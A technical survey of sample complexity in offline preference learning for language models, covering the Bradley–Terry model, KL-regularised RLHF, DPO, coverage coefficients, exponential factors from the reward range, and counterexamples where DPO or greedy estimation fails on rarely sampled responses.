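# Offline preference learning from human feedback: how coverage, near-zero probabilities and the reward range set the number of comparisons needed

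## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Offline preference learning trains a language model on human judgements collected before training begins. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, and mark the one they prefer. A training algorithm then adjusts the model so that responses of the preferred kind become more likely. The algorithm has only this fixed set of comparisons and cannot obtain labels for other responses.

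Learning from a fixed set of comparisons is a common practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. Preference training is now one part of a longer post-training process that also includes instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, note that developers typically collect the comparisons once and keep them fixed because human labels are expensive and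 slow to gather.

The theoretical question is how many comparisons are enough. Answering it requires a model of how the data are generated, an objective for the algorithm, a measure of how far the algorithm falls short of that objective, and a measure of how well the data suit the task.

### The data and the preference model

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|x) to each response a given a prompt x. A language model is a policy that writes its response token by token, but the theory usually treats the whole response as a single action. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) defend this simplification on the ground that the model's choice of tokens is the only source of randomness as it writes. Treating whole responses as actions makes the set of actions finite but extremely large.

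Each of the n data points starts with a prompt x drawn from a fixed distribution. A sampling policy μ generates two responses to it independently, and a person picks one. The data point records the prompt, the preferred response a⁺ and the rejected response a⁻. Often μ is the reference policy π_ref, the model from which training starts, but developers also reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from a model they do not have. For that case, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) suggests first training a stand-in reference policy to imitate the preferred responses.

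"Offline" here means that the set of human labels is fixed. The methods that Song and colleagues call online are also offline in this sense, because they draw new responses from the model during training but score them with a reward model trained only on the fixed comparisons. In the on-policy methods that Kim and colleagues study, by contrast, an annotator labels a new batch of responses after every update.

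To connect labels with quality, nearly all of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r(x,a), and a person prefers a to b with probability

P(a ≻ b | x) = exp r(x,a) / (exp r(x,a) + exp r(x,b)) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses of equal reward win half the time each. A lead of 1 in reward wins about 73% of comparisons, a lead of 5 about 99.3% and a lead of 6 about 99.8%. The last two figures are hard to tell apart from data, which is where the exponential factors of later sections begin. The model excludes cycles, in which people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. It also makes only differences of reward visible, since adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes no probability. Most theorems assume in addition that rewards lie in an interval of length R_max, the reward range.

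### The objective, its solution and DPO

Maximising an estimated reward outright would push the model towards whatever responses the estimate happens to overrate. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point, and it measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

This is the average, under p, of the logarithm of how much more likely p makes a response than q does. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. The KL-regularised objective, for one prompt, is

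J_β(π) = E_π[r(x,a)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses from π and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Over many prompts one takes the average.

The maximiser has a closed form. Writing the reward as β log exp(r/β) and gathering both terms under one logarithm gives

J_β(π) = −β Σ_a π(a|x) log[π(a|x) / (π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β))].

The denominator is not a probability distribution, but it becomes one on division by its sum Z(x). Call the result π_β:

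π_β(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x), and so J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_β).

Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the optimal policy is π_β, which reweights each response's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward.

The rest of this section uses an example in which a prompt has three possible responses, one common, one uncommon and one rare. Their probabilities are π_ref = (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy is about (0.74, 0.20, 0.06), so the best response stays rare. With β = 1/4, the optimal policy is about (0.03, 0.14, 0.84).

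Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula into a training method, direct preference optimization (DPO). Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,a) = β log(π_β(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

The sum Z(x) is hopeless to compute for a language model, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. Human preferences can then be written in terms of the optimal policy alone, with no separate reward. DPO replaces π_β by a candidate π and picks the candidate under which the observed labels are most likely, by minimising

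L(π) = −Σ log σ(β log[π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)] − β log[π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)])

over the n comparisons. The quantity log π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) is the log-ratio of the response, and β times the log-ratio acts as an implicit reward. DPO is thus ordinary maximum likelihood for the Bradley–Terry model, with policies standing in for reward functions. Training needs no reward model and no sampling.

The KL penalty in J_β averages over every response the new policy might write, whereas the DPO loss depends on π only at responses in the dataset. The loss doesn't determine how the remaining probability is spread over other responses; that depends on how the model generalises. For this reason, *Beyond RLHF* (2025) describes DPO's lack of an explicit regulariser as a weakness.

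### Three measures of error

Let π̂ be the policy that an algorithm returns. Theorems in this field bound its error in three ways.

Regret is the expected reward of a comparison policy minus that of π̂, with no penalty subtracted from either. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure and allows any comparison policy, optimal or not.

Regularised regret is J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂), the amount by which π̂ falls short of π_β when both are also penalised for departing from π_ref. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure. It equals β·KL(π̂‖π_β) exactly, by the identity above. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) also uses this equivalence to recast the RLHF objective as the approximation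 of a target distribution.

The remaining measure is the KL divergence between π̂ and a target policy, used as the goal itself. Kim and colleagues and *Beyond RLHF* both bound KL(target‖π̂), which has its arguments in the opposite order from the KL divergence in regularised regret.

A bound of ε means different things for regularised and plain regret, because the regularised objective depends on β. In the three-response case with β = 1, a learner that finds π_β exactly has zero regularised regret. Its expected reward is about 0.32, while always giving the rare response earns 2, so its plain regret against that policy is about 1.68. At β = 1/4, a learner that finds π_β exactly has a plain regret of about 0.19.

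The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters just as much. Suppose a learner reproduces π_β at β = 1 but drops the rare response and rescales the other two. Its regularised regret is about 0.06, but KL(π_β‖π̂) is infinite because the target assigns 6% probability to a response that the learner never produces. *Beyond RLHF* converts one direction into the other under an assumption that bounds log-probabilities, but the conversion introduces a constant that is exponential in the bound.

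The word "target" refers to two different policies. For Kim and colleagues, the target is π_β. *Beyond RLHF* takes an ideal language model π_t as the target and assumes that people prefer a to b with probability π_t(a|x)^γ / (π_t(a|x)^γ + π_t(b|x)^γ), for some γ > 0. This is a Bradley–Terry model with reward γ log π_t. Putting that reward into the formula for π_β gives a policy proportional to π_ref·π_t^(γ/β), which in general is not π_t. Two methods trained on the same data can therefore each converge to their own target and learn different policies.

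Zhao and colleagues note that plain regret of at most ε requires at least order 1/ε² samples, while order 1/ε can be enough for regularised regret. This is because J_β is curved at its maximum, so a small error in the policy lowers J_β only by an amount of the order of the error squared, and a statistical error of order 1/√n becomes a loss of order 1/n. Much of this apparent gain disappears when the guarantee is converted to plain regret. Pinsker's inequality bounds differences in probability by the square root of the KL divergence, so a policy at divergence ε from the target can fall short of the target's expected reward by an amount of order R_max·√ε. Reducing that shortfall to ε requires a divergence of order ε², and hence again about 1/ε² comparisons. *Beyond RLHF* argues that existing analyses of DPO and RLHF have different theoretical targets, so their guarantees cannot be compared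 directly. This criticism seems fair, and it applies to rates as much as to constants.

### Sample complexity and coverage

The sample complexity of a method is the number of comparisons n that suffices for error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An upper bound shows that some method succeeds with that many, and a lower bound shows that no method can succeed on every problem with fewer. For regret, a typical upper bound has the form

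n of order C·log(|Π|/δ)/ε²,

leaving out factors that depend on the reward range. |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Because it enters through its logarithm, a very large class costs comparatively little. C is a coverage coefficient, and it describes how well the data suit the policy one wants to learn about.

Huang and colleagues define the coefficient for a policy π as an average of probability ratios,

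C^π = E_π[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)],

taken over prompts and over responses from π. They assume that π_ref also generated the data; where another model did, its probabilities belong in the denominator. C^π equals 1 when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that are rare in the data. A stricter version takes the largest ratio, max π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x), in place of the average, so it is never smaller than C^π. Zhao and colleagues write C^π for this maximum. Here C^π always means the average, and the maximum is the worst-case coefficient.

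| Policy in the three-response case | C^π | Worst-case coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| π_ref itself | 1 | 1 |
| Always the common response | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the uncommon response | 11 | 11 |
| Always the rare response | 100 | 100 |
| π_β with β = 1 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| π_β with β = 1/4 | 70 | 84 |

For a policy that always gives the same response, both coefficients equal one over the probability of that response in the data. They differ for mixed policies. At β = 1, the optimal policy makes the rare response six times as likely as before but still seldom gives it, so the average stays close to 1.

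When the coefficient is 100, few comparisons involve the rare response. Among 100 random pairs from π_ref, about 17 contain the uncommon response and about two contain the rare one. There is a 13% chance that the rare response never appears. About 82 of the pairs consist of the same response twice and carry no information. The estimated reward of the rare response therefore depends on about two human choices. Suppose that, contrary to the rewards above, its reward is 1 lower than that of the common response. It would still win both of two comparisons against the common response about 7% of the time. Maximum likelihood would then set its estimated reward as high as the assumed bounds allow, and a policy based on that estimate would move to a bad response. About 500 pairs are needed to expect ten comparisons with the rare response.

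These ratios don't reflect what a learner may know about how rewards are related, so they can overstate the difficulty. Zhao and colleagues construct a problem with three actions, one of which can be made arbitrarily rare but has a reward equal to the sum of the other two. The learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. As the rare action becomes rarer, the density ratio grows without limit, but a coefficient based on prediction error stays below a constant because data on the two frequent actions already determine the rare one's reward. *Beyond RLHF* and Kim and colleagues also use coefficients based on prediction error. For a language model, whether these coefficients are much smaller than the density ratios depends on how well a reward learned on common responses generalizes to rare ones.

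The theorems differ in which policies must have a small coefficient. Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only one good comparison policy, and n scales with the C^π of that policy. All-policy coverage requires the data to cover every policy the learner could return, and n scales with the largest C^π in the class Π. Suppose the uncommon response were the best of the three. Then n would scale with 11 under a single-policy guarantee and with 100 under an all-policy guarantee, because the data would have to keep the learner from wrongly choosing the rare response. The gap is far wider with real prompts. If Π contains every policy that always gives one fixed response, the all-policy coefficient is at least as large as the number of possible responses. Huang and colleagues associate single-policy guarantees with pessimism, which means scoring a policy lower where the data leave its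 reward uncertain, and all-policy guarantees with methods that use the estimated reward without this adjustment.

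## How an error bound is built, and where exponentials enter it

Nearly all of the proofs reach their bounds in the same three steps. First, maximum likelihood limits the error in the predicted probability that one response beats another. Inverting the logistic function then turns this into a limit on the error in rewards. Finally, a change of distribution converts the limit on reward error under the sampling policy μ into one under the policy being evaluated. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) gives the cleanest version of the argument, for comparisons between whole sequences of actions. Inverting the logistic function introduces a factor exponential in the reward range, and the change of distribution can introduce a factor exponential in R_max/β. These factors have different causes, so a method can remove one without removing the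 other.

### From labels to win probabilities

Let p* be the true probability that response a beats response b, p the probability predicted by a candidate policy's implicit reward, and p̂ the prediction of the maximum-likelihood candidate. The proofs assume realisability, meaning that one of the candidates predicts the true probabilities.

The natural measure of error here is the squared Hellinger distance, which for a single pair is

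H²(p, q) = (√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))².

H²(p, q) is at least (p − q)². With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of H²(p̂, p*) over new pairs from μ is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Let h be a candidate's average squared Hellinger distance from the truth. For each label, the square root of the ratio of the candidate's probability to the true probability has expected value 1 − h/2. The product of these roots over n independent labels therefore has expected value (1 − h/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nh/2). Maximum likelihood can only choose a candidate that gives the labels at least as high a likelihood as the truth does, and for such a candidate the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most exp(−nh/2). Once h exceeds 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n, that probability is below δ/|Π|, so by a union bound over the |Π| candidates, the probability that any candidate with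 h this large has a product of at least 1 is below δ.

With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about 0.0034. Its square root is 0.058, so the typical error in a predicted win probability is at most about six percentage points. This calculation does not depend on the reward range.

Real models have continuous parameters, so there are infinitely many candidates. Zhan and colleagues therefore replace |Π| with a bracketing number, the number of pairs of upper and lower bounds needed to enclose every candidate to a given precision. For rewards that are linear in d features, the logarithm of the bracketing number is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor, so the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

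### From win probabilities to rewards

The slope of the logistic function at z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), which is at least ¼·e^(−|z|). By the mean value theorem, any two reward differences u and v therefore satisfy

|σ(u) − σ(v)| ≥ ¼·exp(−max(|u|,|v|))·|u − v|.

If both the true and the predicted differences lie between −R_max and R_max, rearranging and squaring gives

(error in reward difference)² ≤ 16·exp(2R_max)·(error in win probability)².

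Zhan and colleagues write this factor as κ², where κ is one over the smallest slope of the curve on the relevant interval. Their argument works for any increasing curve, with κ adjusted accordingly. For the logistic curve, κ equals 2 + exp(R_max) + exp(−R_max), which is about 5 at R_max = 1 and 150 at R_max = 5. The simpler expression 4·exp(R_max) is up to four times as large but grows at the same rate.

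In the example with 10,000 comparisons, multiplying 0.058 by κ limits the typical error in a reward difference to about 0.29 when R_max = 1. When R_max = 5, the limit is 8.7, which is barely informative because two numbers between −5 and 5 can't differ by more than 10. Reducing that limit to 0.29 would take about 870 times as many comparisons, or close to nine million.

Huang and colleagues have a larger factor at this step, because the implicit rewards of their candidates may span a wider range than the true rewards. Their training loss clips predicted differences to the interval from −2R_max to 2R_max. The appendix to their paper then limits the average squared error of the clipped differences to

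128·R_max²·exp(4R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The exponential is about 55 at R_max = 1 and 4.9×10⁸ at R_max = 5. The stated theorem follows from the proof in the appendix, but not from the proof sketch in the main text, which prints the smaller factor V_max·exp(2R_max). Undoing the clipping multiplies the error by a further factor of order V_max/R_max, so the implicit reward bound V_max is a multiplier and does not appear in the exponent.

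Part of exp(4R_max) is an artefact of the lemma used to invert the curve. Suppose the true reward difference lies within R_max of zero. If the predicted difference lies at most 1 outside that range, the slope of the curve between the two is at least ¼·exp(−R_max − 1). If it lies further out, the win probabilities differ by at least ¼·exp(−R_max − 1), while clipping keeps the true and predicted reward differences within a small multiple of R_max of each other. In both cases, inverting the curve multiplies the error by a factor of order R_max·exp(R_max). Squaring this factor gives exp(2R_max), up to a polynomial factor, which is the rate Zhan and colleagues obtain.

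The reward range in a bound also depends on how the analysis describes the rewards. Zhan and colleagues compare their factor exp(2R_max) with an earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues for linear rewards, where the exponent is four times the product of a limit on the size of the feature vectors and a limit on the size of the parameter vector. That product is at least R_max and may be much larger, because it assumes the feature and parameter vectors can point in the same direction, even if they never do.

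Some theorems omit the exponential factor from the stated bound. *Beyond RLHF* gives a rate of order 1/n and leaves out constants that depend only on B, its limit on how far a log-probability lies from its average under the sampling policy. Rewards in that framework are γ times log-probabilities, so two of them can differ by up to 2γB. Inverting the logistic function over this range introduces a factor of up to 16·exp(4γB). At γB = 5 the exponential is again 4.9×10⁸.

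### How many labels a reward gap needs

Where the curve is flatter, more labels are needed to tell two reward differences apart. Suppose an annotator compares the same two responses repeatedly and independently, and we want to know whether their rewards differ by g or by g + 1. At a minimum, the standard error of the observed win rate must be no larger than the difference between the two predicted win rates.

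| Reward gaps to tell apart | Predicted win rates | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50% and 73.1% | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 88.1% and 95.3% | 20 |
| 5 and 6 | 99.33% and 99.75% | 370 |
| 8 and 9 | 99.966% and 99.988% | 7,500 |

Asking for two standard errors would multiply every count by four.

When the reward gap between two responses is large, nearly all of the information comes from upsets, the comparisons in which the worse response wins. An upset happens about once in 3,000 comparisons at a gap of 8 and about once in 8,100 at a gap of 9. On average, 7,500 comparisons therefore produce 2.5 upsets at a gap of 8 and 0.9 at a gap of 9, about as many as 20 comparisons produce at gaps of 2 and 3, respectively. Each additional unit of reward gap makes upsets rarer by a factor close to e, so the number of comparisons needed at a gap of g grows like e^g.

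This grows more slowly than exp(2R_max), the rate that comes from squaring the logistic inequality. Squaring the inequality overstates the number of comparisons needed because it assumes that a given error in win probability is equally hard to detect everywhere, when labels are less noisy if the outcome is more certain. Over n comparisons, the win rate has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n when the responses are equally good and only 0.018/√n when the reward gap g is 8. As g grows, the difference between neighbouring win rates shrinks like e^(−g) and its square like e^(−2g), but the variance of a label also shrinks like e^(−g). The number of comparisons needed is proportional to the variance divided by the squared difference, so it grows like e^g.

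The Hellinger distance already accounts for this reduction in noise, but the standard proofs lose that benefit when they replace H² with the smaller quantity (p − q)². Inverting H² directly limits the squared reward error to about 5κ·H², compared with κ²·H² in the standard proofs. In the example with 10,000 comparisons and R_max = 5, the limit on the typical reward error falls from 8.7 to 1.6. The factor is still exponential in the reward range, and no sharper inversion can remove it, because the label counts in the table follow from the Bradley–Terry model. This does not settle whether a learner has to measure large gaps this precisely to find a good policy.

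### From the sampling policy to another policy

So far the errors are averages over pairs from μ. A trained policy may often produce responses that μ seldom produces, and the reward estimate for those responses can be much worse than average.

Let e(a,b) be the error in the estimated reward difference between a and b, and let s² be the average of its square over pairs from μ. To evaluate a policy π, draw a from π and keep b from μ. The second response has to stay because comparisons reveal only differences of reward, so each policy's score needs a common baseline. Reweighting by the probability ratio and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

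E_{a∼π, b∼μ}|e(a,b)| = E_{a,b∼μ}[(π(a|x)/μ(a|x))·|e(a,b)|] ≤ √(E_μ[(π/μ)²])·s = √(C^π)·s.

The last equality holds because the average of (π/μ)² under μ equals the average of π/μ under π, which is C^π with μ in the denominator.

How much the inequality overstates the error depends on which responses the estimate gets wrong. The three responses from before have probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and the policy that always gives the rare one has C^π = 100. If the estimate is wrong by 1 about the rare response and right about the others, s is about 0.14 and the inequality gives 1.4, which is close to the true average error under the policy, 0.99. If the estimate is wrong by 1 about the common response only, the inequality gives 4.2 and the true figure is 0.9. The coverage coefficient allows for the case in which all the error is on the responses that the data cover worst.

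To obtain regret, suppose the learner returns the policy π̂ with the highest estimated reward. Its estimated reward is at least that of the comparison policy π, so π̂ can only be worse in truth if the estimate is too low for π or too high for π̂. Adding the two errors gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ (√(C^π) + √(C^π̂))·s,

where J is the expected reward without a penalty. With the standard inversion, regret of at most ε then requires

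n of order κ²·(C^π + C^π̂)·log(|Π|/δ)/ε².

The coefficient of π̂ depends on the data, and replacing it with the largest coefficient of any policy in the class gives an all-policy guarantee. The main positions on coverage differ on whether an algorithm can avoid this second term.

A coefficient based on prediction error can replace C^π here. Zhan and colleagues use the largest ratio, over all candidate rewards, of the average error under the target policy to the root mean square error under the data. The average is signed, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the second response is drawn from one of the data distributions, the coefficient is at most the square root of the worst-case density ratio.

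*Beyond RLHF* relates the squared error under the target policy directly to the squared error under μ, then uses a quadratic approximation to the KL divergence. The proof therefore needs no square root and keeps the 1/n rate, but the bound still includes the factor from the logistic curve.

### The exponential in the probability ratio

Coverage can also introduce an exponential factor. The KL-optimal policy π_β weights responses by exp(r/β), so the ratio π_β/π_ref can be as large as order exp(R_max/β), as Huang and colleagues note. This is about 22,000 when R_max = 1 and β = 0.1. The table compares it with the factors from the logistic curve.

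| R_max | β | Logistic curve, exp(2R_max) | Logistic curve with clipping, exp(4R_max) | Probability ratio, exp(R_max/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 55 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 55 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 22,000 | 4.9×10⁸ | 150 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 4.9×10⁸ | 5×10²¹ |

The exponential from the logistic curve depends on how decisive the annotators are. It would remain even if the data covered every response equally well, but would disappear if annotators reported numerical rewards. The exponential in the probability ratio depends on how strongly the objective favours high rewards, and numerical rewards would not change it. If every reward and β are doubled, the optimal policy and its probability ratios stay the same, but the preferences become more decisive and exp(2R_max) is squared.

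The ratio can reach exp(R_max/β) only for sufficiently rare responses. No policy can give a response a probability above 1, so the ratio can't exceed one over the response's reference probability. In the three-response example with β = 1/4, exp(R_max/β) is about 3,000, but the rarest response has reference probability 0.01, so no ratio can exceed 100, and the largest is 84. For language models, this cap does little to limit the ratio, because a particular hundred-word response usually has an extremely small probability.

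The average coefficient C^π can be much smaller than the largest ratio. For the KL-optimal policy, C^π is at most (E + 1)²/(4E), or about a quarter of E, where E = exp(R_max/β). At R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this maximum is about 5,500, and C^π reaches it when one response in about 22,000 has the highest reward and all the others have the lowest. If the highest-reward response is much rarer, with probability one in a billion, its ratio is still about 22,000, but C^π is only about 1.5 because even the optimal policy almost never produces that response. A theorem stated with the average coefficient can therefore give a reasonable bound where one stated with the worst-case coefficient does not.

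Lowering β to put more weight on reward raises this exponential. Huang and colleagues argue that this causes problems for DPO, because its candidate class must contain the KL-optimal policy, and hence at least one policy with ratios this large. Keeping β high would limit the ratios but hold the learned policy too close to the reference policy, so β has to fall as the dataset grows. The exponential comes from the KL penalty, and a penalty that grows faster with the ratio can avoid it.

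### Longer responses

Longer responses can make both factors larger. If a policy makes each token 1.1 times as likely as the sampling policy does, it makes a 100-token response about 14,000 times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage can equal C at each step while coverage of whole sequences of H steps equals C^H.

They also show that good coverage at each step is not enough when people compare whole sequences. Put in terms of two-token responses, their construction uses data that contain only AB and BA in equal shares, so each token appears half the time in each position. Suppose that either every A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing, or the reverse. AB and BA earn 1 in both cases, so the labels are coin flips and can't be used to tell the cases apart. The best response is AA in one case and BB in the other, with a reward of 2. Any policy's expected rewards in the two cases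 add up to 2, so in at least one of them it earns no more than 1, however many comparisons it was learned from.

The reward range can also grow with length. If a sequence's reward is a sum over its steps, R_max may be proportional to H, and κ then grows exponentially with H. Zhan and colleagues avoid this in a setting where annotators compare single actions. There the exponent depends on how much total reward an action loses relative to the best one when all later actions are optimal, and this loss can stay small in a long sequence. However, the annotators' choices must then reflect each action's value assuming optimal later actions, which is harder to judge than which of two finished responses is better.

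## The position that the data must cover every policy the learner could choose

The regret bound for a learner that maximises its estimated reward contains two coverage coefficients, one for the comparison policy π and one for the learned policy π̂. A developer may have reason to think that the data cover a good π, but nobody chooses π̂ in advance, and maximisation tends to favour policies that the data cover badly. A plain likelihood method does not adjust its reward estimates for uncertainty. The more responses there are with uncertain rewards, the more likely it is that one of them gets a higher estimate than the best response, and the learned policy then selects it instead.

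### Greedy maximum likelihood with linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(x,a) of d known features. For a language model, φ could be the output of the network without its last layer. Their main lemma shows that the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

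(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) of order (d + log(1/δ))/n,

up to a factor from the slope of the logistic curve. The matrix Σ is the average of (φ(x,a) − φ(x,b))(φ(x,a) − φ(x,b))ᵀ over the compared pairs. If no pair differs in some direction of feature space, Σ gives that direction zero weight, and the lemma puts no limit on the error there.

Zhu and colleagues then construct a four-action problem in which the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Some actions must stay badly covered as n grows, because otherwise the estimates would converge.

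A smaller example shows how more data can fail to help. Let y₁ be the best response and y₃ a response whose reward is 1 lower. Suppose n − 1 comparisons are between y₁ and another response y₂, and one is between y₁ and y₃. With probability 27%, y₃ wins its only comparison. Its estimated reward then rises to the upper limit, as with the rare response in the earlier example, and the greedy policy always gives y₃. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.27 whether n is a hundred or a million, even though y₁ appears in every comparison. With ten such bad responses, each compared once with y₁, the chance that at least one wins is 96%. This argument has force because a language model has far more than ten rarely sampled responses to each prompt.

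Zhu and colleagues link the result to over-optimisation, where the true reward first rises and then falls as training pushes the estimated reward up. The theorem reveals a problem with greedy use of the estimate more than with the data, because a pessimistic version of the method has regret of order 1/√n on the same four actions. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for every estimator that uses only offline comparisons. This bound also depends on coverage, but it does not distinguish greedy methods from pessimistic ones.

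### The counterexample for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can be wrong in the same way. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means the ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) must be at most a constant C_glo for every policy, prompt and response. If the learner may choose any policy, π_ref must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. Their counterexample has one prompt and three responses, and π_ref never produces y₃. Here is the counterexample with numbers filled in.

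1. Let π_ref = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and β = 1, and let y₁ and y₂ have rewards 1 and 0. The KL-optimal policy is π_β = (0.73, 0.27, 0), since it can only reweight responses that π_ref already produces.
2. Take a candidate whose implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both too low by 0.1. Its mean squared reward error under π_ref is 0.01, so on the data it looks accurate.
3. An implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, up to a constant. Lowering both by 0.1 therefore multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.1), which gives 0.66 and 0.24.
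4. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the remaining 0.095 goes to y₃.
5. Since π_ref(y₃) = 0, the KL divergence from π_ref is infinite and J_β of the candidate is −∞.

The same construction works for any positive error. A root mean square error of s gives y₃ a probability of 1 − exp(−s/β). At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 gives y₃ a probability of 63%.

The assumption in step 2 favours DPO because it limits the error in each reward, whereas comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Multiplying the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by the same factor leaves the difference between their log-ratios unchanged. A policy that gives y₃ with probability 99% and divides the rest between y₁ and y₂ in the ratio 73 to 27 therefore has the same DPO loss as π_β, and more comparisons between y₁ and y₂ cannot distinguish the two policies. Song and colleagues prove a matching result for identity preference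 optimisation (IPO), which fits log-ratio differences with a squared loss. A policy that minimises the IPO loss exactly can still give y₃ almost any probability. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already examined when DPO converges to the optimal policy, and found that its solution is undetermined on responses that the optimal policy uses but the data never contain.

The proposition shows that some policy fits the data and still fails, but not that training would find that policy. Whether it would depends on the optimiser and on how the network generalises.

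The loss can be far too large even when π_ref has no zeros. A language model with a softmax output gives every response some probability, so its KL divergence from π_ref is always finite. In another construction by Song and colleagues, a response has reference probability 1/m⁴, and the implicit reward overrates it by m while being exact elsewhere. The mean squared error is then 1/m², yet the policy weights the response by exp(m/β)/m⁴. Suppose m = 20, β = 1 and all true rewards are equal. The response has a reference probability of about 6 in a million and the mean squared error is 0.0025, but the learned policy gives this response more than 99.9% of the time. Its regularised regret is about 12.

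### How bounded rewards help RLHF

A reward model can make an error of 20 only if its outputs can be that large. Song and colleagues assume that the reward model used in RLHF returns values between −R′ and R′, which developers can enforce by clipping or normalising its output. They concede that without this assumption RLHF could fail on the counterexample too, because an unbounded reward for y₃ would lead the policy to choose it.

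With the bound, the learned policy cannot move arbitrarily far. It has the form π_ref·exp(r̂/β)/Z, where r̂ is the estimated reward, and therefore

KL(π̂‖π_ref) = E_π̂[r̂]/β − log Z ≤ (E_π̂[r̂] − E_{π_ref}[r̂])/β ≤ 2R′/β.

Jensen's inequality gives log Z ≥ E_{π_ref}[r̂]/β, so RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from π_ref. If C_KL is the largest density ratio among those policies and s is the root mean square reward error under π_ref, the bound on regularised regret is of order C_KL·s. For DPO under global coverage, it is of order C_glo·s. Since C_KL is at most C_glo, the bound for RLHF is never worse.

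How much better it is depends on how one uses the assumption. Song and colleagues point out that a policy with a small KL divergence can still have a very large density ratio. Suppose R′ = β = 1, so the KL limit is 2, and some response has a reference probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that gives this response 8% of the time, and otherwise follows π_ref, has a KL divergence of 1.93. This is within the limit, but the density ratio is 8×10¹⁰, not far below the 10¹² that global coverage would have to allow for this response.

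Bounded rewards also limit the ratio directly. Estimated rewards differ by at most 2R′, so no response can become more than exp(2R′/β) times as likely as under π_ref. With R′ = β = 1, that is a factor of 7.4, however rare the response. If π_ref generated the data, they therefore cover every policy that RLHF could return, with a coefficient of at most exp(2R′/β). RLHF does not need global coverage because it chooses from a smaller set of policies, and all-policy coverage still holds within that set.

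*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a guarantee of this kind for the KL-regularised objective. A greedy method needs the data to cover only the reference policy, and order 1/ε comparisons suffice. The bound for a learned reward model has a multiplier of 6η·exp(2η + 1), where η plays the role of 1/β, so the multiplier is about 8×10¹⁰ at η = 10.

Song and colleagues show that the guarantee in terms of C_KL would also apply to DPO if every policy with a KL divergence above 2R′/β were removed from its candidate class. This cannot be done in practice for a language model, so their hybrid method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty estimated from the model's own samples. A KL constraint alone does not reproduce the direct limit on density ratios, because it permits policies like the one with ratio 8×10¹⁰. For the same reason, Song and colleagues conjecture that covering only the optimal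 policy is not enough for KL-regularised RLHF.

### Reward dimension, policy dimension and β

The comparison so far assumes that both methods estimate rewards equally well on the data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, drop that assumption. Their rewards are linear in d_R features and lie between 0 and 1, and their policies are log-linear in d_P features, which means that log π is a weighted sum of features up to normalisation. Leaving out logarithms and the constant from the logistic curve, the statistical part of the regret is

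- for RLHF, of order Λ_R·√(d_R/n);
- for DPO, of order Λ_P·d_P/(βn).

Both methods aim at the regularised optimum instead of π_opt, the policy that maximises the true reward without a penalty. As a result, they can also lose up to β·KL(π_opt‖π_ref) in true reward.

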